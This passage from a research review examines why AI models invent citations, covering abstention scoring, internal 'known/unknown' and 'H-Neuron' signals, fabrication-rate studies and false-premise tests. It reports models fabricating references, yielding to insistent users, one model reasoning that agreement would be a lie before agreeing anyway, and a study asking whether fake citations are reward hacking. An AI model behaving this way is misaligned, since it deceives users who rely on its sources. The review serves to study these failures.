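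They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If that threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3.) If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering then earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75.

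| Chance that the answer is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model's expected score is always higher when it answers than when it declines. If the penalty is 3 points, a model that is 70% sure of a case citation does better to decline. Someone filing papers in court might well want a stricter rule, such as a penalty of 9 points, under which the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

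The arithmetic is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the references they produced, so we don't know how much of the problem comes from scoring. Permitting a model to leave things out is not enough to stop fabrication. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, and most of its references still contained false details. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. But two of the models that Topaz and colleagues tested declined fairly often, so guessing is not inevitable.

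### What a familiar name does

To decline at the right moment, a model needs some internal way to distinguish what it can recall from what it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in three small open-weight models: two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1.

Researchers asked the Gemma models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate signals, to look for signals that distinguished the two groups. Some were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smallest model, one of the signals for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan",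 and to the film "20 Angry Men" but not "12 Angry Men".

Changing these signals changed how the models answered. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smallest model 100 questions about unknown things, and it declined to answer some of them. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, it declined almost all of them, and it even declined to answer a question about a famous player. When they removed that signal, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" signal had only a slight effect overall, though in one example it caused the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. These effects were all weaker in the two larger models.

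Suppose a user asks for a famous judge's opinion on some narrow point. The model has seen the judge's name many times, so the "unknown" signal should stay weak and the model should be more likely to answer. But the model can recognise the judge without being able to recall the opinion, which may not even exist. A familiar name could therefore remove a reason to decline without supplying the missing fact. The name might also help the model find a real opinion, and these experiments don't show which effect is larger. They involved players and films, not judges, authors or citations.

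The misspelled names suggest that a user who gets a name or title slightly wrong may set off the "unknown" signal and get a refusal, while a user who gets a famous name right but misremembers what that person wrote may not. Nobody has shown this for references, but if it is true, the second mistake is more dangerous.

### Is hallucination a kind of compliance?

Gao, Chen and colleagues argue in *H-Neurons* (December 2025) that sycophancy and invention have a common source, although the first looks like going along with the user and the second like lacking the facts. Their paper followed case studies that linked hallucination to activity inside models, including Ferrando and colleagues' study and Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

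A neuron in a language model is one of many small units whose activity the model combines at each step. Gao and colleagues asked six open models trivia questions, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, and measured how much each neuron contributed as the model wrote its answer. They then trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from as few neurons as possible. It needed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, and they named these H-Neurons.

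The classifier also worked on other kinds of questions, though not in every case. For Gemma 3 27B, it correctly classified 83.6% of answers to trivia questions and 95.9% of answers to questions about things that don't exist, compared with 65.2% and 58.2% for a classifier using random neurons. For Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly classified only 43.1% of answers to questions about nonexistent things, less than the random-neuron classifier.

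Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from zero (switched off) to three. Increasing the activity generally made models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, to drop a correct answer when the user wrote "I don't think that's right", to follow misleading text and to obey harmful instructions. The increase was not always steady, and in the smallest model sycophancy rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call the common factor over-compliance, meaning that the model satisfies the request at the expense of truth or safety, for example by inventing an answer.

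In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues re-examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using two models with 4 billion parameters each (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size). They again predicted hallucinations from a handful of neurons, very well on biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance on one set of general questions.

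However, the particular neurons mattered less than the name "H-Neurons" suggests. In one model, 19 of the 22 neurons the method picked behaved much like others it had passed over. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave partly different neurons. The method seems to pick a few representatives of a larger group.

The causal test by Cavus and colleagues is hard to interpret. Switching off the chosen neurons lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, and switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The difference is small, and because the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, a model that declined to answer more often instead of guessing would have looked less accurate. Cavus and colleagues did not test false premises or sycophancy, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the part of the original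 paper that matters most here.

Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a comparison when predicting errors, but they describe no such comparison for the four behaviour tests. Tripling the activity of almost any group of neurons might impair a model, and an impaired model might accept more false premises because it reasons worse.

Chen and colleagues' work on references is a further reason to doubt that one general tendency to comply produces every error. They trained a separate error detector for each part of a reference in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on their own part and between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others. The detector for a false title, for example, was almost useless for finding a false author. If one tendency produced every error, each detector should have done clearly better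 than chance on the other parts. Separate signals also fit better with the references that have a correct first author and invented co-authors.

They also found neurons linked to errors in each part of a reference. Switching off those linked to title errors raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off those linked to author errors raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Each test used only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references. The same method did not help with years or journals.

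The claim that "hallucination is over-compliance" is therefore too strong. Over-compliance may well help explain why a model answers when it should decline, but it can't explain why the model lacks the correct co-author names. Chen and colleagues' requests named only a topic, so they contained no mistaken user belief for the models to go along with, yet the models still got most author lists wrong. When Dukanovic asked Claude to format a citation to a real article, complying would have meant giving the correct citation.

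Most of the evidence from inside models also comes from short factual questions. Gao and colleagues' largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the others had 27 billion or fewer. None of these teams could examine the internals of the commercial models that lawyers and researchers mostly use. Chen and colleagues did study references, but they examined neurons in only one model and only on computer science.

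## How often models invent references when asked for them

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Later studies have reported rates from under 1% to 98%.

In most of these studies, the user gives the model a subject or a passage but no details of the reference wanted. The studies therefore show how often models fabricate references without details from a user's memory, which could help or mislead them.

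### Twenty-six models and a missing reference

The widest comparison of models is the missing-reference test that Topaz and colleagues published in September 2026. They gave 69 biomedical passages to 26 models from eight developers and asked for the full reference with an identifier. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026, and none could search the web. GPT-4o faced a similar task with Hancock's "[cite]", except that Topaz and colleagues asked for the reference outright.

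They looked up every title in four indexes and sorted the 24,518 responses into four groups.

| Outcome | What the model supplied | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | A title that matches no indexed paper | 55.4% |
| Verifiable | A real paper, with an identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | A real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Declined | No reference | 1.7% |

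Even among verifiable references that named individual authors, only 51.7% had the correct author list. Of all responses, 14.9% were correct in every field the researchers checked.

Some models were much better at finding a paper than at getting its details right. Claude Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references in 77.6% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%. But Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those references, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. Opus 4.6 had the best record of all 26 models, but just 54.6% of its responses were right in every field.

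The five models first released in 2026 fabricated references 35.3% of the time and got every field right in 31.8% of responses. That is an improvement, but the averages depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, fabricated references 98.4% of the time and never gave a verifiable one. For every developer with models of several sizes in the test, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references.

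Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer in 52.1%. It supplied a reference in the remaining 47.9%, so about one in five of the references it supplied (21.3%) did not exist. Sonnet 4.5 fabricated a reference in 13.0% of responses and hardly ever declined, so its fabrication rate was higher than Opus 4.8's per request but lower per reference supplied.

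The choice of passages may have made the task harder than usual. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was a fabrication that the team had previously found in print, so there was no real paper to recover. A model could still succeed by naming any real paper, but perhaps none quite fit those passages. The titles the models produced bore little resemblance to the published fakes, and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched, so the models were not simply repeating those fakes.

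Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages. Some of the verifiable references could therefore be misused authorities.

### A larger sample with a puzzling total

For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Naser collected 69,557 references from ten commercial models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in each developer's range. Naser classed between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of each model's references as hallucinated. By field, the share ranged from 26.6% in AI and language processing to 50.1% in structural engineering.

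Naser also compared requests for the most important and influential ("seminal") papers on a topic with requests for significant advances between 2020 and 2025. The fabrication rate was 55.0% for seminal papers and 74.1% for recent ones, and it was higher for recent papers in all ten models. Naser attributes this to older, famous papers appearing more often in the training text, which agrees with Niimi's finding about citation counts.

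These two rates are hard to reconcile with the others. Naser counted 29,028 of the 69,557 references (41.7%) as hallucinated. If all the references had come from the two kinds of request, the overall rate would be between 55.0% and 74.1%.

Much of the difference probably comes from a third task, in which Naser gave the models lists of candidate papers and told them to pick five. The total appears to include those picks, and models rarely invent references when they can copy from a list. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), another study in which models chose from papers shown to them, at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched nothing on the list. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst model in Naser's ranking, the figure was 0.36%.

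Naser may also have counted each title only once when comparing the two requests. Removing duplicates would raise the hallucinated share, because real references tend to recur from one run to the next and invented ones mostly don't. The chi-squared statistic reported for the comparison (917.6) would fit a sample of roughly 23,000 references, only a third of the total, if the two requests produced similar numbers. The range of 11.4% to 56.8% therefore probably understates how often these models hallucinated references on open requests.

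Naser's definition of a hallucination, by contrast, inflates the rate. The checking program scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a real record, and anything below 80 counted as hallucinated. But 58.3% of the failed references scored between 65 and 79, and most of these were probably real works. Naser had an AI model with web search check 75 of them, and it found 71 to be genuine. Counting the whole group as real lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, with a range across models of 9.3% to 23.8%.

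Naser's figures can't be corrected for both problems at once, so we can't use them to estimate how often these models fabricate references when asked an open question. Comparisons between the models are more reliable, and they suggest that a newer model is not necessarily a safer source of references. GPT-5-mini did better than the older GPT-4o-mini under both the strict and the loose definition, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 under both.

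### Agreement between models

Naser suggested, based on the same data, that a user could filter out bad references without looking them up. Titles produced by only one model matched a real publication 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles produced by two models and 95.6% for those produced by three or more. Asking one model the same question three times also helped. Titles that appeared once were real 28.6% of the time, while those that appeared at least twice were real 88.9% of the time.

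This makes sense, because different models are unlikely to invent the same title. But if the analysis included the picks from supplied lists, some models agreed only because Naser had shown them the same papers. That would make the filter look more accurate than it is for someone starting without a list. The filter also discards real papers that only one model produces, which may well be the obscure ones a researcher most needs help finding.

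Naser's third filter is a small program that classifies a reference as real or invented from its text alone. Invented references tended to have fewer authors and seldom used "et al." The program classified 79.1% of references correctly, compared with 58.3% for calling every reference real. On models it had not seen in training, it scored 0.834 on average, where 0.5 is chance. That might be good enough to decide which references to check first, but not which to leave unchecked, especially as many of the "hallucinated" examples it was trained on were probably real.

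### When nobody asks for a citation

Naser ran a control with no request for references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. Naser concludes that users' requests induce hallucinated citations and that models have no intrinsic tendency to produce them.

However, the control's instructions included "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the question repeated the point. The result shows that these models can obey an instruction not to cite, but not what they do when nobody mentions citations.

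*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came closer to testing that. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and other academic subjects to twelve versions of three open models. Some were base models, and others had gone through one or more stages of later training. With no added instruction, the later versions gave at least one fabricated citation in about 34% of responses. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, this rose to 74%. When it asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, the rate was 45%, so length explains only part of the increase.

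Asking for citations clearly matters, but the models also fabricated many without the extra instruction. Some of the questions themselves asked for a citation, so even this was not a clean test. The rates are also approximate, because Naboulsi relied mainly on an AI judge to decide which citations were real. Naboulsi checked 150 by hand and found that the process had caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and that about one in five of the citations it flagged as fabricated were real.

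Even if a better control produced zero citations, that wouldn't show that users cause fabrication, because a model that gives no references can't give a false one. Asking for a source is also what a careful reader should do. Topaz and colleagues made the same requests of all their models, and fabrication rates ranged from 10% to 98%, so the request alone can't explain them.

Naboulsi's comparison of base models with later versions bears on whether later training teaches models to guess. For questions about real but obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from about 5% in the base models to 57% in the final versions, with most of the rise in the first stage of later training. Much of the rise occurred because the final versions cited sources far more often, in 76% to 84% of their responses, compared with 5% to 21% for the base models. Later training may have rewarded answers that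 looked well sourced, or it may have taught the models to follow instructions. Naboulsi considers the first explanation possible but unproven, because nobody tested it by changing the reward during training.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether a model invents more references when there is less literature to learn from. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, each with at least 20 references. They requested a general review and a specialised review about digital treatments for each of three mental disorders. These ranged from the widely studied major depressive disorder to the much less studied body dysmorphic disorder, in which people become preoccupied with perceived flaws in their appearance.

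GPT-4o produced 176 references, and 35 of them (19.9%) did not exist.

| Disorder | Fabricated in general review | Fabricated in specialised review | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

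The difference between depression and the other two disorders is large and fits the pattern in Niimi's and Naser's results. The evidence on specialised requests is weaker, because they produced more fabrications for two of the disorders but fewer for the third, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

GPT-4o wrote only one review for each combination, so one unusually bad response could have skewed a whole cell of the table. The statistical tests also treat the references as independent, although those in a single review share a prompt and a conversation, so the results look more certain than they are.

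"Specificity" here means a narrower subject. A request for papers on digital treatments for binge eating is more specific than one for papers on binge eating, but it includes no details the user remembers about a particular paper. The experiment therefore can't show whether adding an author's name or a year would help.

Linardon and colleagues also found that a working DOI was weak evidence that a reference was real. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Of the 141 real references, 64 contained at least one error.

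Rates were also high in another narrow field, neurocritical care, which is intensive care for brain and nerve conditions. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found that 27% of the references from GPT and 50% of those from Grok, xAI's model, were fabricated. The study had no broader specialty for comparison, though, so these rates might reflect the models more than the narrow field.

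### What web search changes

"Deep research" agents go further than chatbots with ordinary web search, running a long series of searches and writing a report from the results.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web addresses that ten commercial LLMs and deep research agents cited in response to research questions. It counted an address as hallucinated if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that measure, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses they cited.

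The two deep research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight ordinary search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over an agent's many steps, but the gap comes from one product and may not apply to agents in general.

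Agents also cite much more, which increases the number of invented addresses a reader sees. Google's agent gave about 113 addresses per question, of which about 15 would be invented at a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent gave about 41, of which one or two would be invented.

A rate for invented web addresses isn't directly comparable to the 55.4% that Topaz and colleagues found for references. A real article can be cited with an invented address, and a real page that was never archived could be counted as invented once it disappears. Rao and colleagues also did not test the same systems with search switched off.

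Two smaller tests of research agents found very few fabricated scholarly references. *BizSage* (2026) checked 20 literature surveys from each of several research systems, including its own. It found no invented references among BizSage's 894, but five invented references from a second system and two from a third. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which gave agents unsolved biomedical questions, about 35 of the 4,863 identifiers they cited (0.7%) did not exist.

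GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, did much worse than the others on *OpenBioRQ*, and about 15% of the identifiers it gave did not exist. Most of the nonexistent ones were clinical trial registration numbers that the model produced from its training instead of looking them up. This is fairly good evidence that looking identifiers up keeps the rate of invented ones low.

Search does not prevent other errors. About 40% of the real references from the second system in the *BizSage* test came from unrelated fields, and checking only that each reference existed would not have caught them.

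### The newest models

Published tests cover older models than the ones people use now. The most recent model in Topaz and colleagues' sample came out in May 2026, and most of the other studies used older ones. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists a section on factual hallucinations but no separate section on invented references.

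*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the earlier Claude Fable 5, reports that the model recalled more facts than any other in one set of general knowledge tests. It ranked only 15th on a measure of how often models give a wrong answer when they could have admitted ignorance. A model like that might know many more references than its predecessors and still invent one when it doesn't know. Measuring how often this happens would require testing the model on references.

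### Why the rates differ so much

Reported rates of invented references vary partly because models and tasks differ. Rates differ greatly between models even on identical passages, obscure and recent subjects are harder than famous ones, and a model that can search or choose from a list is less likely to invent a reference. The rest of the variation comes from how the rates are measured, and it can be just as large.

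The checking method alone can greatly change the measured rate of fabrication. In the first check of the *OpenBioRQ* citations, the program recorded a paper as missing whenever a database temporarily refused a request because it had received too many. This inflated the count of fabrications more than tenfold, until the researcher repeated the failed lookups. Naser's rate falls by more than half if near matches count as real.

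Studies also use different denominators, so their figures can differ even when the models are equally unreliable. Linardon and colleagues report the share of *references* that don't exist, while Naboulsi reports the share of *responses* containing at least one fabrication. If each reference independently has a 20% chance of being fabricated, a response with two references has a 36% chance of containing at least one fabrication, and a response with eight has an 83% chance.

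A model can invent a smaller share of its references and still produce more fake ones if it cites more sources per response. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports how often eight models mentioned sources while attempting research-level mathematics problems, and what share of those mentions an AI judge considered fake. The share ranged from 5.3% to 22.2%. Between an older and a newer large model in Alibaba's Qwen series, it fell from 22.2% to 14.7%. But the newer model mentioned about 33 sources per attempt, up from 20, so the average number of fake ones rose slightly, from 4.5 to 4.8.

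These figures are also better evidence about papers than about court decisions. Naboulsi included federal case law and found that asking for citations increased fabrication there too, and Dahl and colleagues have tested models on legal questions. But a lawyer can't assume that a rate for biomedical references applies to cases, which have different databases and citation formats and, for most trial court orders, far fewer mentions in the training text.

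## What changes when the user supplies part of the reference or a false premise

Those fabrication rates mostly come from requests that didn't include half-remembered details of a reference. To measure the effect of such a detail, researchers would have to make the same request with and without it and compare the fabrication rates.

In a made-up example, Okafor and Lindqvist published a paper in 2014 on reaction times among night nurses, and nobody called Halloran has ever written on the subject.

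| Detail supplied | Request | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A paper on reaction times among night nurses | Any real paper on the subject, or "I don't know" |
| Correct but incomplete | Okafor's paper on reaction times among night nurses | The 2014 paper, or "I don't know" |
| Partly wrong | Okafor's 2009 paper on the subject | The 2014 paper, with the year corrected |
| Wholly false | Halloran's paper on the subject | That the model knows of no such paper |

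If a model fabricates a reference in 20% of its answers to the first request and 30% of its answers to the third, the wrong year adds 10 percentage points to the fabrication rate. The relative risk, the rate with the wrong year divided by the rate without it, is 1.5.

A study should report results separately for each kind of detail the user supplies, because a correct surname might help as much as a false one harms, and an average of the two would then show no effect. Each answer should also contain exactly one reference. Otherwise, a detail that led the model to offer one paper instead of five would lower the share of answers containing a fabrication, even if each reference were just as unreliable.

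No published study seems to have varied whether the user supplies a remembered detail and then counted fabricated references. Several come close, but each varies something else or counts something else.

### A range of publication years

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* reports the closest test. Four models without web search answered 144 research questions, giving five references each. They then answered the same questions after being told to cite only papers from a certain range of years. A program searched two scholarly indexes for every reference, labelling it fabricated if nothing there resembled it and unresolved if something partly did.

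| Model | Fabricated, any year | Fabricated, within a range of years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 15.7% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 45.1% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 39.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 44.2% | 45.5% | 1.0 |

The two commercial models fabricated far more references when they had to keep to the date range. The two open models already did badly without that restriction, and their results hardly changed. All four followed the instruction, with at most 2.6% of any model's references dated outside the range, but they often did so by inventing papers with suitable dates.

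Unlike the years people remember, these ranges all ended in 2025 and typically covered about five years, so the models had to cite recent work, where their knowledge is weakest. A range in the 1990s might have had a smaller effect, or none.

The size of the increase also depends on how the unresolved references, about half of the total, are counted. The researchers checked 35 of them by hand and found that 16 were fabricated. Applying that share to all the unresolved references raises every fabrication rate, but it cuts the ratio for Claude Sonnet from 2.2 to 1.6 and for GPT-4o from 1.6 to 1.4. The test is good evidence that a condition in the request can increase fabrication, but weak evidence about the effect of supplying a year the user remembers.

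### Correct but incomplete details

A correct detail from the user can change the kind of error the model makes as well as how often it makes one. If the user supplies a real title in full, the model only has to copy it, so the reference will almost always point to a real paper, but any other part of the reference can still be wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for references to 931 real papers. (BibTeX is a format that stores a reference as labelled fields.) Each request gave the full title and the first author's name, or both names for two-author papers, but not the year, journal, volume or DOI. The models could search the web.

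Every field was correct in 50.9% of the references. Of the individual fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% were fabricated, and 1.0% came from a different paper or the wrong version of the right one. The share of correct fields was 92.7% for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones, and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

When a reference had the wrong year, first author or type of publication, the journal and DOI were also wrong in roughly three-quarters of cases or more. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the model had substituted another record for the one requested. A user who supplies a correct title may therefore get a reference whose details mostly belong to another paper.

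These requests are more like Dukanovic's request, where the lawyer had the article, than like requests from people who only partly remember a source, since few of them would know its exact title. The experiment also had no version without the title, so it can't show how much the title helped.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked who wrote them. They measured error as the share of distinct names across the real and generated lists that were wrong or missing. If a paper has three authors and the model gets the first right but invents the other two, four of the five names are errors, a rate of 80%. The rate exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones. The researchers instructed the models to return only names, which discouraged the models from declining.

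In a multiple-choice version, the models could often recognise authors they had failed to name. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models fail on obscure papers mainly because they cannot retrieve what they have learned, rather than because they lack the knowledge. If so, a correct surname from the user might help the model recall a paper it otherwise could not, though the researchers did not test this.

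In law, models often get a citation wrong even when the user supplies the case name. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, gave models the names of 5,000 real Supreme Court cases and asked for the citations. GPT-4 gave a wrong citation 62.1% of the time and declined to answer 9.5% of the time. Meta's open model Llama 2 was wrong 94.1% of the time.

The same researchers found that when the models were given the citation for a Supreme Court case, they almost never misidentified the court that decided it. The citation identifies the court because the *United States Reports* contain only Supreme Court decisions. The series for federal appeals courts covers 13 courts, and the models named the wrong one 49% to 70% of the time. A correct detail helps most when it leaves only one possible answer, which a surname or a year rarely does.

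An experiment could vary how much correct detail the model gets. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) used material that would suit this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 real computer science papers from references obscured to different degrees, using different search tools. Every request described a particular paper, so the design can compare more detail with less, but it has no requests without any detail.

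Even the number of papers requested can change how a model responds. In *PaperAsk* (2025), GPT-5 refused 66% of requests for references to several known papers at once, though it succeeded when asked for the same papers one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash always returned the number requested, but 35% of its responses to requests for ten papers contained made-up preprint identifiers that led to different papers. Both models had correct details, so the difference lies in how each handled a request it could not fully meet.

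### Dissents that nobody wrote

Dahl and colleagues were also the first to test false premises in legal research. In one test, they named a real case and a real judge and asked language models what the judge had argued in dissent, when the judge had written no dissent in that case. In a second test, they asked what year a Supreme Court case was overruled, when it never had been. Each test used 1,000 cases from each level of court it covered. The table gives the share of answers that accepted the false premise.

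| Model | False dissent, Supreme Court | False dissent, appeals courts | False overruling, Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 84.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 40.8% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

Llama 2 scored very well here only because it also rejected true premises. It often replied that a real case or judge did not exist, which counted as a success. GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5 on dissents and better on overrulings, so in these results the more capable model was not consistently better at resisting false premises.

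The overruling question ended with an instruction to provide "the year only". A model that obeyed it could not object to the premise, which probably raised those rates. The dissent question had no such instruction, so its results are better evidence.

The test included no matching questions about real dissents, and none that left the dissent out. The false premise probably still caused most of the invented dissents, because a model asked only what a case decided has little reason to invent a dissent by a particular judge. But the user had supplied a real case with its correct citation, so citing that case for the imaginary dissent would be misusing an authority rather than fabricating a citation. The tenant's lawyer who asks for "the 2016 appeal where Judge Harlow dissented" names no case, so the model would have to find or invent one. The test did not measure how often models invent a case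 in that situation.

Models could also be too ready to confirm that a case exists. In an appendix, Dahl and colleagues asked about invented cases with plausible citations, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*. GPT-3.5 called 66.1% of the invented Supreme Court cases real, along with 79.9% of the appeals court cases and 96.8% of the trial court cases. PaLM 2 called between 17.1% and 70.6% real, depending on the court.

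ChatGPT's assurance to Schwartz about *Varghese*, a supposed appeals court decision, was probably weak evidence that the case was real. When asked whether appeals court cases existed, GPT-3.5 answered yes for 99.7% of real ones and 79.9% of invented ones. If a user thinks a case is as likely to be real as not, a yes from such a model should raise that estimate only from 50% to about 56%.

GPT-4 accepted no more than 6.6% of the invented cases at any level of court, and Llama 2 accepted none. Dahl and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards denying that any case exists. Llama 2 did deny every real case when the prompt included a few worked examples. But the questions about invented cases came without examples, and without them GPT-4 denied only 17% to 24% of real cases and Llama 2 only 16% to 30%. Both models could therefore tell real cases from invented ones fairly well. Names like SolarFlare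 Technologies may have made the invented cases easier to spot.

### How firmly the user states a false belief

A user can suggest a false premise or insist on it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested the difference in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They put roughly 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge to models, each in five ways.

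One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. In the neutral request, the user asked whether this was true. In the mild one, the user mentioned having heard it and asked for more information. In the firm one, the user called it widely accepted and asked for supporting evidence. In the fourth, the user asked for help writing an article that confirmed the claim, and in the fifth, the user demanded a report confirming it.

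An answer counted as accurate if it disagreed with a false claim or agreed with a true one. The table gives results for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and for Qwen 3 32B with it turned on.

| Request | GPT-OSS, false claims | GPT-OSS, true claims | Qwen 3, false claims | Qwen 3, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 72.7% | 46.8% | 78.9% | 66.9% |
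| Mild belief | 59.4% | 66.4% | 70.5% | 74.7% |
| Firm belief | 47.9% | 62.6% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| Writing request | 30.0% | 69.6% | 61.3% | 81.5% |
| Writing demand | 15.5% | 75.7% | 52.9% | 87.2% |

Stronger requests made both models less accurate on false claims and generally more accurate on true ones. A user's stated belief seems to push the model towards agreement whether or not the belief is right. If details the user remembers work the same way, the model should tend to accept them, which would help when they are correct and harm when they are wrong.

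Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. About 12% contained invented evidence, which is the closest these results come to fabricated citations. Almost all of those were responses to the two kinds of writing request. These requests accounted for half the sample, so nearly a quarter of the sampled responses to them contained invented evidence.

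But the writing requests change the task as well as the premise. A report requires evidence, and asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in Naboulsi's tests even without a false premise. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a neutral writing request, such as one for a report on which side of the Nile the Sphinx stands. The step from the neutral request to the mild one is a cleaner comparison. It lowered accuracy on false claims by 13.3 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 8.4 for Qwen. This is a moderate effect on agreement, but the comparison doesn't measure invented sources.

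Newer models do much better at first. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, put 100 questions with false presuppositions to four commercial models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models failed to give the correct position in 2% to 8% of their first replies. A second language model then played a stubborn user who kept offering new arguments. Counting the initial failures, the models had given way on 25% to 51% of the questions within five turns and on 65% to 97% within 25.

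In one of these conversations, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie, then agreed anyway in its reply. This suggests that a lawyer who misremembers a case might take a greater risk by replying "no, I'm sure there was a dissent" than by asking the original question. However, few people would argue for 25 turns, and a single objection is much more common.

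The low initial failure rates may not carry over to citations. These questions came from an internet forum where people ask for simple explanations, and a model can learn how traffic lights work, or why a common misconception is wrong, from many texts. To know that Judge Harlow did not dissent in any 2016 eviction appeal, it would need something close to a complete list of the judge's opinions, because hardly anyone writes down that a particular judge did not dissent in a particular year.

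### Details that fit the answer

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested whether a premise's usefulness to a model affects how readily the model questions it. Each test item was a school mathematics problem with a missing fact and an added premise that nothing in the problem supported. In one version, the premise supplied a number the model could use, such as "given that Jones sells each of them for $3". In the other, the premise was useless, such as Jones being born in Ohio.

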